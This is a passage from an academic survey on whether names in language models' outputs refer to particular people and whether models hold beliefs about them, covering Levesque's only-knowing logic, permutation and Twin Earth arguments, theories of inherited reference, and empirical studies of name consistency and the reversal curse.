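This restriction is severe in some cases. A child who can tell from the last digit whether a number is even has the right belief about every numeral she sees, if we ignore the limits of memory and patience. This language can express whether two numerals are the same, but not which digits they contain, so no sentence in it could state what she knows. A richer language might state it as a short rule. Whether anything a language model has learned could be stated in one sentence is a separate question.

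Levesque's operator for total knowledge is O, for "only knowing". Oφ is true if the open worlds are exactly the worlds where φ is true. For a factual φ there is only one such set of worlds, so Oφ determines every belief. Schwering and Pagnucco also prove this uniqueness for a version with several agents. Belle and colleagues illustrate the operator with a subject who knows only that a or b has P. The subject then also knows that at least one thing has P without the subject knowing that it does.

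O is slightly too discriminating, because removing one world from the set of open worlds can make Oφ false without changing any belief. Levesque therefore considers only *maximal* sets of worlds, to which one cannot add a world without changing some belief. For these sets, Pratt-Hartmann proves that O and TK agree on every factual φ.

When φ is itself about the subject's beliefs, Oφ may not determine what the subject believes. Levesque needed such sentences because he wanted O to capture reasoning by default, such as concluding that the bird Tweety can fly because one knows nothing to the contrary. Suppose that all a subject believes is Bp → p, "if I believe that p, then p". If it believes p, the conditional is true only in the worlds where p is true, so only those worlds are open and the subject does believe p. If it doesn't believe p, the conditional is true in every world, so every world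 is open, including those where p is false, and the subject indeed doesn't believe p. The description therefore fits both a subject that believes p and one that doesn't. A tester who wants to use O to determine everything a subject believes has to start from a factual sentence.

Even then, working out the beliefs can be impossible. Schwering and Pagnucco describe a theorem by Levesque that reduces questions about the beliefs of a subject who only knows φ to questions about what follows from factual sentences. To find out whom the subject believes to be a spy, one takes each numeral in φ, and one numeral not in φ to represent all the others, and checks whether φ implies that the person it names is a spy. But no algorithm can determine in every case whether one first-order sentence follows from another.

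The same problem affects the axioms. Levesque proved that his axioms for only knowing yield every valid sentence of the language without quantifiers. Joseph Halpern and Gerhard Lakemeyer proved in 1995 that the axioms do not yield every valid sentence of the full language. *Multi-Agent Only Knowing* notes the further difficulty that one axiom applies only to consistent sentences. A computer can check consistency in propositional logic but not in first-order logic.

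Better axioms would not solve this. *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* reports that no complete set of axioms can be recursive, meaning that no computer program could recognise which sentences were axioms. This is because "if φ is all that the subject knows, it does not believe ψ" is valid exactly when ψ does not follow from φ. With a complete and recursive set of axioms, a computer could list every case in which one factual sentence does not follow from another, and it can already list every case in which one does. By running both lists until the relevant case appeared, it could decide any question of first-order logic, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can do this.

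## Which object a model's name picks out

Levesque could stipulate which object each standard name denotes because he was designing a language. Nobody has stipulated what the names in a language model's answers denote, so a tester needs another reason to think that the model's "Pelé" denotes Pelé. Two arguments, one about reinterpreting a language and one about duplicate models, suggest that she cannot get this reason from the answers alone, even if she has every answer the model would ever produce.

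### Reassigning all the words together

W. V. Quine gave a version of the permutation argument in *Ontological Relativity* (1968), and Hilary Putnam developed it in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). They showed that one can reinterpret a language's names and predicates together, so that they refer to different things, without changing which of its sentences are true.

Suppose that Ann, Boris and Carol are the only people there are, and that Ann is the only spy. Now move every name along by one person, and move the predicate along in the same way:

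| | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" denotes | Ann | Boris |
| "Boris" denotes | Boris | Carol |
| "Carol" denotes | Carol | Ann |
| "Spy" applies to | Ann only | Boris only |

On the new interpretation, "Ann is a spy" is about Boris, and "spy" now applies to Boris, so the sentence is still true. "Boris is a spy" is about Carol and "Carol is a spy" is about Ann, and both are still false because "spy" applies to neither woman. "Someone is a spy" and "Exactly one person is a spy" are still true.

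This works for any number of objects. Let π be a rule that takes each object to exactly one object, never takes two objects to the same one and reaches every object. If a name used to denote d, it now denotes π(d), and a predicate applies to π(d) exactly when it used to apply to d. "Taller than" holds between π(d) and π(e) exactly when it used to hold between d and e. Simple sentences keep their truth values because π reinterprets their names and predicates in the same way. So do sentences with "someone", because π(d) makes such a sentence true exactly when d used to. Putnam extended the result to possible worlds. He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, while the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible world.

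Self-knowledge questions do not help here, although they distinguished Ada from Wanda. If we apply the same π in every world of Levesque's logic, B Spy(a) and ∃x B Spy(x) keep their truth values. A tester could therefore learn from the answers that there is someone whom the subject believes to be a spy, but not who that person is.

The weak point is the assumption that an interpretation is correct if it gives every sentence the right truth value. Quine accepted the consequence and held that there is no fact about what words refer to except relative to a translation into another language. Most philosophers instead look for a further condition that a correct interpretation must meet.

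David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), proposed that, other things being equal, a word refers to the most natural candidate. On the new interpretation, "spy" means something like "person who comes just after a spy in the order Ann, Boris, Carol, Ann". This is a contrived property that nobody would have reason to talk about, so the usual interpretation is better by Lewis's criterion.

But suppose we swap only Boris and Carol. "Spy" still applies to Ann alone, so it is as natural as before, even though two of the three names now refer to different people. A richer language would have predicates that apply to Boris and not to Carol, and the swap would make those predicates less natural. So Lewis's proposal works better the more a subject has to say about someone. If a model's only output about a minor footballer is that he once played in Portugal, many people fit the name equally well.

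The other main reply is that a name refers to a person only if that person has the right causal connection to its use. Boris played no part in how people came to use the name "Ann", so it doesn't refer to him. Putnam objected that this is "just more theory", because "cause" and "refer" are words too and can be reinterpreted along with the others. Lewis answered that the names must really have the right causes, whatever anyone's sentences mean. The requirement is not that the *sentence* "names refer to what caused their use" come out true.

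Lewis seems to be right about this, but that doesn't help a tester who has only a list of answers, because the list doesn't show what caused them. If the model accepts images, she can supply some of the causes herself by photographing Ann and asking who is in the picture, knowing that the input came from Ann. This is still a behavioural test, and a better one than asking about Ann in words, though it can't be done for Aristotle.

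### The same model on two planets

Putnam's Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, which looks and tastes like water but is not H₂O. People there refer to XYZ when they say "water", and they did even before anyone on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. The example supports externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside its user's mind.

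The example is easy to adapt to language models. Suppose a different man on Twin Earth was called "Pelé" and had exactly the same career, and people there wrote exactly the same texts about him. Engineers on each planet train a model on those texts, using the same program and the same random numbers, so the two models have identical weights and give identical answers to every prompt. But if the models have beliefs about anyone, on externalist views ours has beliefs about our Pelé and theirs has beliefs about his double.

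Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) describe a similar case in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on the writings of English* speakers would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on ours. Their example changes the meaning of a whole body of training text, while the table above changes the meanings of three names.

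The duplicate argument limits tests of a model's internal states as well as behavioural tests. The two models have the same weights and differ only in their histories, so examining their internal states would not distinguish them either.

An opponent of the argument will deny that reference depends on history and say that both models believe the same thing, perhaps that whoever won three World Cups with Brazil was a footballer. If "Brazil" is also short for a general description, then both men fit, and the belief the models share isn't about either man in particular. The tester can still use her test to find out what the models believe, but she won't have found a belief about a particular person, which is what she was looking for.

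A more helpful reply is that the tester knows which planet she is on. The argument shows that a model's answers do not entail what its names refer to, but she could still find this out from other evidence, as people do with one another. In practice, the difficult cases involve two people on the same planet with the same name.

### Inheriting a name from the training text

People ordinarily assume that a model's "Pelé" refers to the same person as their own. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend this assumption in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They consider the objection that a model receives only strings of characters, and that nobody could work out what a string refers to from its form alone. They reply that the strings in the training text have histories.

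They give the example of Luke, who reads an article consisting of one sentence, that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. It was Gödel who proved this, so Luke has learned nothing true about Peano. Yet if he repeats the sentence, he says something false *about Peano*, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to the man. Applied to models, the argument runs:

1. What a name refers to depends on its history in a community of speakers, and not on what the person using it knows.
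2. The names in a model's training text have such histories.
3. A model is connected to the community closely enough to inherit the reference of its names.
4. So the names in the model's outputs refer to what they refer to in the training text.

The second premise is hard to deny. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, attacks the first by asking why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. A good answer must cite something true of H₂O but not of oxygen. The history of the word doesn't provide it, since every event in that history that involved water also involved oxygen. Saying that we defer to chemists doesn't help either, because they too use "water" for impure samples, and for different mixtures depending on the experiment. The same problem arises for names. Whenever somebody has used "Pelé" in front of Pelé, his left foot has been there too, so those uses don't explain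 why the name refers to him and not to his foot.

This shows that a causal history is not enough to give a word its *original* reference. It is less damaging to the idea that models inherit reference, because however "Pelé" came to refer to the man and not the foot, human speakers had settled that before any model read the name. So premise 1 can allow intentions a role in establishing the original reference, and the argument then depends on premise 3. Ostertag accepts that models could inherit reference if they could intend to refer, or if inheriting a name did not require deferring to other people's use of it, but he doubts that either condition holds.

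The doubt comes from Kripke, whose account of names is the usual model for such arguments. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. If I hear "Napoleon" and give the name to my pet aardvark, I don't meet this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a speaker needs only the very slight intention to belong to the linguistic community. They see no clear argument that models cannot have this intention, though they don't claim to have shown that models do.

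In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Koch tries to do without this step. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states and asks what Kripke's condition requires. It could require an intention about a particular person, to use the name for him, or an intention to use the name for whomever others use it for, or only that one does not intend to use it differently. A model without intentions automatically meets the last requirement. It also matters whether the condition applies when one first learns the name or every time one uses it. Koch concludes that models inherit the reference of names through training, and he extends the conclusion to many general terms.

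The weakest step is to treat the absence of a contrary intention as enough. A device that prints letters at random has no contrary intentions, but if it happens to print "Pelé" it does not refer to anyone. Unlike a model, though, the device has no causal link to earlier uses of the name. A photocopier does have such a link, and Lederman and Mahowald point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to Shakespeare even if the page blew into the machine by accident. So Koch's condition does not seem too weak for *words* to refer.

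Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and prefers an approach inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied what people do by speaking. Koch (2025) defends the Kripkean approach in a reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already proposed a purely causal account in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They argue that theories of reference are modelled too closely on human beings, and that an AI system can refer without any intentions. On their view, a system's name refers to the dominant causal source of the information the system associates with it. Most of what a model associates with "Pelé" ultimately comes from the Brazilian footballer, so the name refers to him, even if some of the information is false.

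This account is weakest when many people share a name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has just one vector (a list of numbers) for "Muhammad". Either the name has no dominant source, or its dominant source is a famous boxer. In the second case, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer.

The objection overlooks how a model uses context. A model starts with the same vector every time a given token appears, but then adjusts it to fit the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain how this separates the two meanings of "racket". During training, the model predicts better if its vectors for "racket" when the word appears near "tennis" and "serve" move away from those when it appears near "din" and "banging". The model can separate different people called Muhammad in the same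 way, at least if the training text contains enough information about each of them.

If a model does not separate two people who share a name, then on Cappelen and Dever's account, which of them the name refers to depends on how much of the model's information comes from each. The Ghanaian footballer Abedi Ayew, known as Abedi Pelé, won the Champions League with Marseille in 1993. Suppose a model says that "Pelé" won three World Cups and the Champions League. If nearly everything else it associates with the name comes from the Brazilian Pelé, it has a false belief about him. If the information came equally from both men, there might be no answer to which one the name refers to.

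### Do words need intentions behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all these accounts. In their view, a word has a meaning on a given occasion only if someone produces it with suitable intentions, language models have no such intentions, and so their outputs are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Most people will still judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. More generally, they argue that any string of sounds or letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which conventions apply. The intention need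 not be conscious. The speaker only needs to have a concept that corresponds to the word and explains why she uttered it.

They support the second premise by arguing that training gives a model information only about which tokens follow which. The model could just as well be processing amino acid sequences, and it cannot represent that its inputs are words. We find its outputs meaningful because we interpret them as if a competent speaker had produced them, much as we might read a sentence that an ant had accidentally traced in the sand.

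An interpretationist would reject the second premise if attributing intentions to a model is the best way to predict what it does. Stone and Stojnić mostly grant the second premise but deny the first. They consider someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She did not intend to use the word "rats", but what she said was still false rather than meaningless, and in a quiz she would lose the point.

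Stone and Stojnić hold that which word a speaker has used depends on how she selected it. Psychologists describe a mental lexicon, in which thinking of a dog activates "dog" and, more weakly, related words such as "cat". If she selects the wrong entry, she utters a word she didn't intend. It counts as that word because the entry goes back, through the people she learned it from, to when somebody coined it. The aardvark's name is therefore a different word from the emperor's, although they have the same spelling. Models also acquire something like lexical entries from text and select among them, so Stone and Stojnić conclude that models produce real words with their usual meanings.

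Stone and Stojnić's example of the rats does not quite prove their point. The speaker did not intend to say "rats", but she did intend to speak English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that this more general intention gave her word its meaning. Stone and Stojnić also compare chatbots with chess programs, whose outputs count as moves although the programs have no intention of following the rules. This is a good comparison, but somebody designed those programs to play chess, and the designers' intentions may stand in for the program's. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* explores this kind of answer for language models. It denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication, but holds that the model's outputs can still be meaningful and true.

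Hattiangadi and Schoubye use English* to argue that models do not preserve the meanings of their training text, because a model would produce the same outputs whatever the text meant. But a photocopier would also make the same marks if the author had been writing in English*, and the copy would then have English* meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. So a machine can pass on a meaning without being sensitive to it, and they need a different reason to deny that models do so. Their other reason is that a photocopier reproduces the author's sentences, whereas a model writes new ones.

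### Names that models invent

Lederman and Mahowald examine this difference. They first defend the view that models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or intentions. On this view, the words in a model's outputs can have only *derivative* reference, like the words on a photocopy.

A program that picked words at random from a text would produce words that refer, but if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing because the words came together by accident. A modern model's sentences are different because the model reliably turns intelligible training text into intelligible outputs, and would write gibberish if trained on gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit the reference of its words from the training text, and can mean something as a whole because that text was intelligible.

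This explanation fails for names that never refer to the relevant thing in the training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts about them. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. In a second example, a model draws a picture with typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

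If the new names refer, and derivative reference has to come from human intentions somewhere, then one should be able to say whose. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- The people who rated the model's replies during training. But models that nobody has trained in this way could probably do the task well enough.
- The people who built the model. But one team might build a model for a chatbot and another team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if the names referred in one case and not in the other.
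- The person who wrote the prompt. But a random process could produce the same prompt by chance.
- The reader. But if a reader's ability to learn something from a sound were enough, then a frog that croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rain would be speaking English.

They consider the reader the most promising of the four, but think more work is needed to rule out the frog. A simpler explanation is that the model itself intends the new name to refer to someone. They conclude that the examples are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, in the undemanding sense that interpretationists give these words.

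Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with doubts about whether the invented names refer at all. Stone and Stojnić agree that the names refer, but deny that reference requires an intention. Suppose a friend plays the same game and produces the same description of Marion Starlight, but was thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and misremembered the facts. According to Stone and Stojnić, the text is still about Robespierre, because he is the one it fits.

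If so, "Marion Starlight" works like "Julius", Evans's name for whoever invented the zip. The name refers to whoever meets a condition, and someone can use it without having a belief about that particular person. The condition may not even pick out one man, since Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and were guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. The example would be stronger if GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre before it wrote the description. A tester could look for evidence of this by returning to the point just after the model introduced the name, letting it continue many times, and asking each time who Marion Starlight is. If the answers vary between Robespierre and Saint-Just, the name probably didn't refer to a definite person at that point.

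### Grounding and referential profiles

The accounts so far are mostly about words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which first appeared in 2023, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how a model's *internal states* could be about anything. According to Rhee's summary in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they distinguish five kinds of connection that people call "grounding": between a representation and the thing it represents, between words and perception or action, between words and other words, between the participants in a conversation, and between words and stored knowledge. Only the first settles what a name picks out. They argue that this connection requires neither a body nor a camera, and that relations between words are not enough to establish it.

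On their account, an internal state is about Pelé if it carries information about him through a suitable causal connection and has the *function* of carrying that information because of how the state was selected. A heart makes a noise as well as pumping blood, but its function is to pump because that is what hearts evolved to do. Training is also a form of selection, since it keeps the parameter changes that improve a model's performance.

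It is doubtful whether this kind of selection gives a state a function that concerns the world. Training may select a state only because it helps to predict that "Três Corações" will come after "Pelé was born in", in which case its function concerns text and not the town. Lederman and Mahowald report that Coelho Mollo and Millière consider training on human feedback critical here, because people reward answers that serve their purposes. Hofweber and colleagues gave a similar reason for thinking that chatbots might have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald object that models not trained on human feedback also produce meaningful text.

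One could answer that the two functions do not compete. People mostly write that Pelé was born in Três Corações because he was, so a state that carries information about his birthplace helps predict text because it carries that information. But this answer works less well for subjects on which people often write falsehoods, because the best state for prediction would then track what people say, even when it is false.

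Rhee accepts that a name can inherit its reference from human use, but thinks this leaves out how a model uses the connection. He also thinks the picture of reference as a hook between one word and one thing is misleading. We can't see such hooks in other people's minds. We judge that someone is referring to Paris because she can answer questions about it, tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. Rhee calls the whole pattern of descriptions, distinctions, inferences and corrections associated with an expression its *referential profile*. In a model, the profile is spread over many numbers, and the context determines which parts are active.

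A profile made up entirely of relations between expressions could fit more than one object. The permutation and duplicate arguments both leave all such relations in place. Rhee can reply that the relations come from human dealings with the world, which left traces in language before the model learned them. But then the profile's history determines its object. The profile itself instead explains how well a model can keep track of that object in conversation, which behavioural tests are well suited to measuring.

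### What a tester would need to know about training

If any of the historical accounts is right, a tester who wants to know what "Pelé" refers to in a model's answers has to find out whether the training passages that contain the name go back, through however many copies, to people who knew or watched the man. This is not in serious doubt for someone as famous as Pelé, but it is a real question for an obscure name that might come from a novel, a hoax or a made-up textbook example.

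She would also need to know how many people or things in the training text share the name, and whether the model distinguishes them. The model's answers are useful evidence here. If it credits Pelé with winning the Champions League, she has reason to suspect that some of its information comes from Abedi Ayew. But to apply Cappelen and Dever's account in a close case, she would have to trace how much of the information came from each man, which requires access to the training text.

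Text written by other models raises a further problem. On Koch's account, a name can pass from people to one model and then to another without losing its reference, just as it can survive being photocopied twice. But if each step requires an intention, the reference is lost at the first model that lacks one. A name can also enter through the prompt. If a user says that her neighbour is called Zed, the training text is irrelevant, and the tester has to know whom the user meant.

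On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a tester who wants to establish which object a model's name picks out needs to know both where the text came from and what the training rewarded. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, no information about the sources would be enough, because she would first have to show that the model has concepts and intentions.

### From a word that refers to a belief about someone

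Even with all this information, a tester would not yet have shown that the model believes anything about Pelé. A word can refer to someone even if whatever produced it has no beliefs about that person, as when a photocopier prints "Shakespeare". Koch says his argument covers only what words refer to, not what a speaker refers to by using them. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar distinction, and Stone and Stojnić set aside the question of whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it produces that sentence.

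Even a subject that certainly has beliefs can use a name to refer to someone without clearly having a belief about that person. Koch imagines Martha, who has lived for years on a remote island and first hears of Barack Obama when someone tells her, falsely, that he was not born in the United States. When she repeats the claim, or asks who Obama is, she is using his name to refer to him. It is less clear that she has a belief about him. She cannot tell him apart from anyone else, so on Evans's view she talks about him without thinking about him. She also fails Kaplan's test, because the name isn't vivid to her. Only a fairly generous theory of acquaintance would count a single false report as enough of a link to him.

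We can also have beliefs about someone without having a name for him, as with Chisholm's stranger on the street corner. So reference and de re belief can each occur without the other, and the historical accounts of names mostly concern reference. They imply that "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" refer to the same man whenever a model uses them, even if the model treats them as the names of two different people.

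## The same object under different names

People, too, can think that two names for the same thing refer to different things. Saul Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) describes Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a beautiful city called "Londres", so he says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). He later moves to a run-down part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without a dictionary or a translator. He finds the city ugly, so he denies the English sentence "London is pretty". He doesn't realise that this is the city he heard about in France, and he would still say "Londres est jolie".

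The disquotation principle, together with translation, implies that Pierre believes London is pretty, because he accepts the French sentence that says so. Applied to the English sentence he accepts, the principle implies that he believes London is not pretty. Yet Pierre may be a brilliant logician who would never knowingly contradict himself, and logic can't help him because he lacks only a piece of geographical information. A stronger version of the principle adds that someone who, on reflection, does not accept a sentence does not believe what it expresses. Pierre does not accept "London is pretty", so he both believes and does not believe that London is pretty, and now we contradict ourselves in describing him. Quine's Ralph at least had two quite different descriptions of Ortcutt, whereas "Londres" and "London" are ordinary translations of each other.

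Suppose a tester asks Pierre whether London is pretty. He says yes in French, however often she rephrases the question, and no in English. She couldn't tell from his answers in one language that he would answer differently in the other. If a belief about the city is supposed to guide what Pierre says about it whenever it comes up, then even stable assent under one name is weak evidence of such a belief.

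Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, argues that we misdescribe Pierre even if we consider only his French opinion. Lewis imagines a world in which the English have beautified Bristol and renamed it, so that the French call it "Londres", while London has decayed into a slum. Everything Pierre believes could be true in that world, and nothing he learned about it would surprise him. But London is not pretty there, so his belief cannot simply be that London is pretty. According to Lewis, his belief is about whatever plays a certain role for him, such as being the city that people told him about in France. London happens to play both this role and the role of the city he lives in. Pierre is consistent because he doesn't know that one city plays both. *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* mentions a blunter response, popular with some philosophers, that people sometimes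 hold contradictory beliefs and Pierre is one of them.

### Changing only the name

Nishida and colleagues built a set of questions called RedirectQA to find out how often language models behave in this way. Wikipedia redirects readers who look up "NYT" to its article on The New York Times, and editors label many such redirects by type, for instance as initialisms, birth names or misspellings. Nishida and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and paired each subject's usual name with the names that redirect to it. This gave them 14,672 facts and 15,888 alternative names. The questions in each pair have the same right answer and differ only in the subject's name. One pair asks for the occupation of David Guetta and then of Jack Back, a name he also records under. They tested 13 models, most of them open models with between 0.4 and 32 billion parameters.

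In a preliminary test on similar questions, the model Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. This figure understates the model's inconsistency, because pairs also count as consistent when both answers are wrong, as they were in 6,775 pairs. Pythia-12B was right under the usual name in 7,106 pairs, but in about 40% of these it was wrong under the alternative name. In another 608 pairs, it was right only under the alternative name. In one example from RedirectQA, Pythia-12B answered that David Guetta was a DJ but that Jack Back, another name for Guetta, was an actor. In another, it answered incorrectly that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly that Pepillo II, the same man, played soccer.

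Across the 13 models, changes of spelling such as a missing accent or full stop did little harm. Aliases and abbreviations did much more harm, and initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Misspellings and other common errors generally fell in between. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, though not always. GPT-4o-mini, the only model without public weights, was not fully consistent either. Nishida and colleagues found much the same pattern when they reworded every question.

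Some of these failures may be correct answers about a different person. The alternative names include 977 surnames and 395 given names. Nishida and colleagues removed any that exactly matched the main English name of something else in Wikidata, but a model may still take a bare surname to refer to someone else. Pseudonyms and full birth names are better evidence because fewer people share them.

If a model stored what it learned separately for each name, its accuracy under a name should depend only on how often that name appeared in its training text. Nishida and colleagues checked this for models whose training text is public by counting how often each name referred to a particular thing and how often that thing appeared under any name. Accuracy rose with both counts. The two counts tend to rise together, so they also calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely accuracy follows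 one count after removing the effect of the other. For Pythia-12B and alternative names, the partial correlation was 0.146 for the frequency of the thing and 0.064 for the frequency of the name. For usual names, the figures were 0.148 and −0.009.

Text about Stevie Wonder seems to help a model a little with questions that use his birth name, Stevland Hardaway Judkins. The correlations are small, though, and could have other explanations. Facts about famous people may be easier to guess. Many alternative names also share a word with the usual name, and that word could carry information from one to the other even if the model has no single record of the person.

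None of the 13 models is close to the strongest of late 2026, so the failure rates are probably out of date. Results for newer models mostly concern related abilities. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests whether a model can choose between two similar people or buildings using facts about them. GPT-5.2 chose correctly in 1,329 of 1,500 cases (88.6%), and did best on athletes (92.8%) and worst on buildings (82.6%). It can therefore usually tell similar things apart, which is close to what Evans required for thinking about a particular thing. But this doesn't show that it would recognise either of them under another name. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports what 36 models said when asked about 136 entities in four wordings. The average recognition rate ranged only from 0.50 to 0.53 across the wordings. Rewording a question therefore seems to matter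 much less than renaming its subject, although a stable average could hide individual answers that change in opposite directions.

### Asking whether two names belong to one person

A tester could also ask the model directly whether two names refer to the same thing. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" They mixed in false cases, made by changing a letter of a name or substituting a similar entity. The model accepted only 33% of the true cases and rejected 71% of the false ones. These rates average 52%, barely better than guessing. The model did about equally well on initialisms and on long versions of names, although initialisms had caused far more trouble in the factual questions.

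One weakness of yes-or-no questions is that a model may prefer one answer whatever the names are. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studied this with people whose names have established forms in both the Latin alphabet and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. It used 601 people with two names each, such as a stage name and a birth name. For comparison, it matched each of them with another person, nearly always one with the same occupation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions in Marathi about whether two names belonged to one person.

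| Model | Same person, Latin | Same person, Devanagari | Different people, Latin | Different people, Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 8.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 40.1 | 14.3 | 97.9 | 99.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 96.6 | 91.8 | 34.1 | 25.2 |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 82.0 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 |

In Devanagari, Qwen answers "no" to nearly everything, while Gemma mostly answers "yes". Gemma accepts almost all the pairs that belong to one person, but this doesn't show that it knows who those people are, because it also accepts most of the false pairs.

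To find out what Qwen could distinguish despite this bias, Gopal and colleagues subtracted its score for "no" from its score for "yes". Normally the model answers "yes" when the difference is above zero. Moving this cut-off to a better value raised Qwen's average accuracy on true and false Devanagari pairs from 0.525 to 0.879, because it had usually given the true pairs higher scores. In Malayalam, which has a different script and belongs to a different language family, Qwen accepted only 5.3% of the true pairs, but a randomly chosen true pair scored higher than a randomly chosen false pair about 92% of the time.

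These scores may have little to do with knowing who the people are. A simple program that compared only the spelling of the two names scored 0.933 on the Devanagari test, higher than Qwen did with its improved cut-off. When Gopal and colleagues replaced the false pairs with pairs of more similar names, the program's score fell to 0.796, while a classifier they trained on Qwen's internal states still reached 0.908. So Qwen seems to have some information beyond these simple comparisons of spelling, though it could come from how familiar the names are rather than from recognising the people.

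Comparisons between whole languages are harder to interpret because the questions may be worse in one language than in another. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) found that models scored higher on machine-translated sentences than on the sometimes ungrammatical sentences made by putting names into fixed templates. Scores also rose when every recognised name for the answer counted as correct. When a model seems to believe something in English but not in another language, the cause may therefore be only a badly formed question or an incomplete list of right answers.

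### Facts that models know in one direction

A model can also fail to connect two facts about someone when her name stays the same and only her place in the sentence changes. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" generally could not go from B back to A. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the "A is B" description is slightly misleading, since swapping A and B does not always give a sentence that follows from the first. It is more careful to describe the failure in terms of a relation and its inverse. A model that has learned that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone should be able to say who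 Mary Stone's husband is, but often it can't.

"Tom's wife is Mary" and "Mary's husband is Tom" state the same fact. If the model believed that Tom and Mary are married, one would expect it to be able to use that belief when asked about either of them.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that this failure must occur in a simplified model. We can picture it as a table with a column for each name in a question and a row for each possible answer. Training on "Tom's wife is Mary" raises the number in Tom's column and Mary's row. When the question is who Mary's husband is, Tom's score is the number in Mary's column and Tom's row. The training leaves that number at zero, so Tom scores no higher than any other candidate.

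Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, showed that the trouble depends on names. They invented facts about imaginary entities, using six relations and their inverses. For some of the entities, the training data contained every fact in both directions, so that a model could learn the general rule. For the others it contained each fact in one direction only, and Wang and Sun tested the other direction. In one version of the experiment, the entities had no names. Each had its own embedding, a list of numbers that stood for that entity and nothing else. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, then learned to reverse the facts. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the depth of the network and the number of entities. (This measure is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking,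 so a model that always ranked it second would score 0.5.)

In another version, Wang and Sun gave each entity a unique two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Transformers trained to predict these names in the usual way got 0.0% of the reversed facts right, whatever their depth.

Wang and Sun suggest two reasons. One is that the model represents Mary in one way when it reads her name and in another way when it is about to produce her name, and nothing makes the two representations match. The other is that learning about one entity disturbs what the model has stored about others with similar names. Let a and b be the internal representations of two entities, and let α and β be the patterns of activity from which the network computes them. If both entities occur in the same step of training, the step changes a by

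Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

Here L is the model's error, η is the step size, and ∂L/∂a is the direction in which changing a would increase the error fastest. The ‖α‖² term changes a to reduce the error. The α·β term adds some of the correction to b, and grows as the two patterns overlap more. So if Tom Smith and Tom Brown produce overlapping patterns because they share a first name, learning something about one changes what the model has stored about the other.

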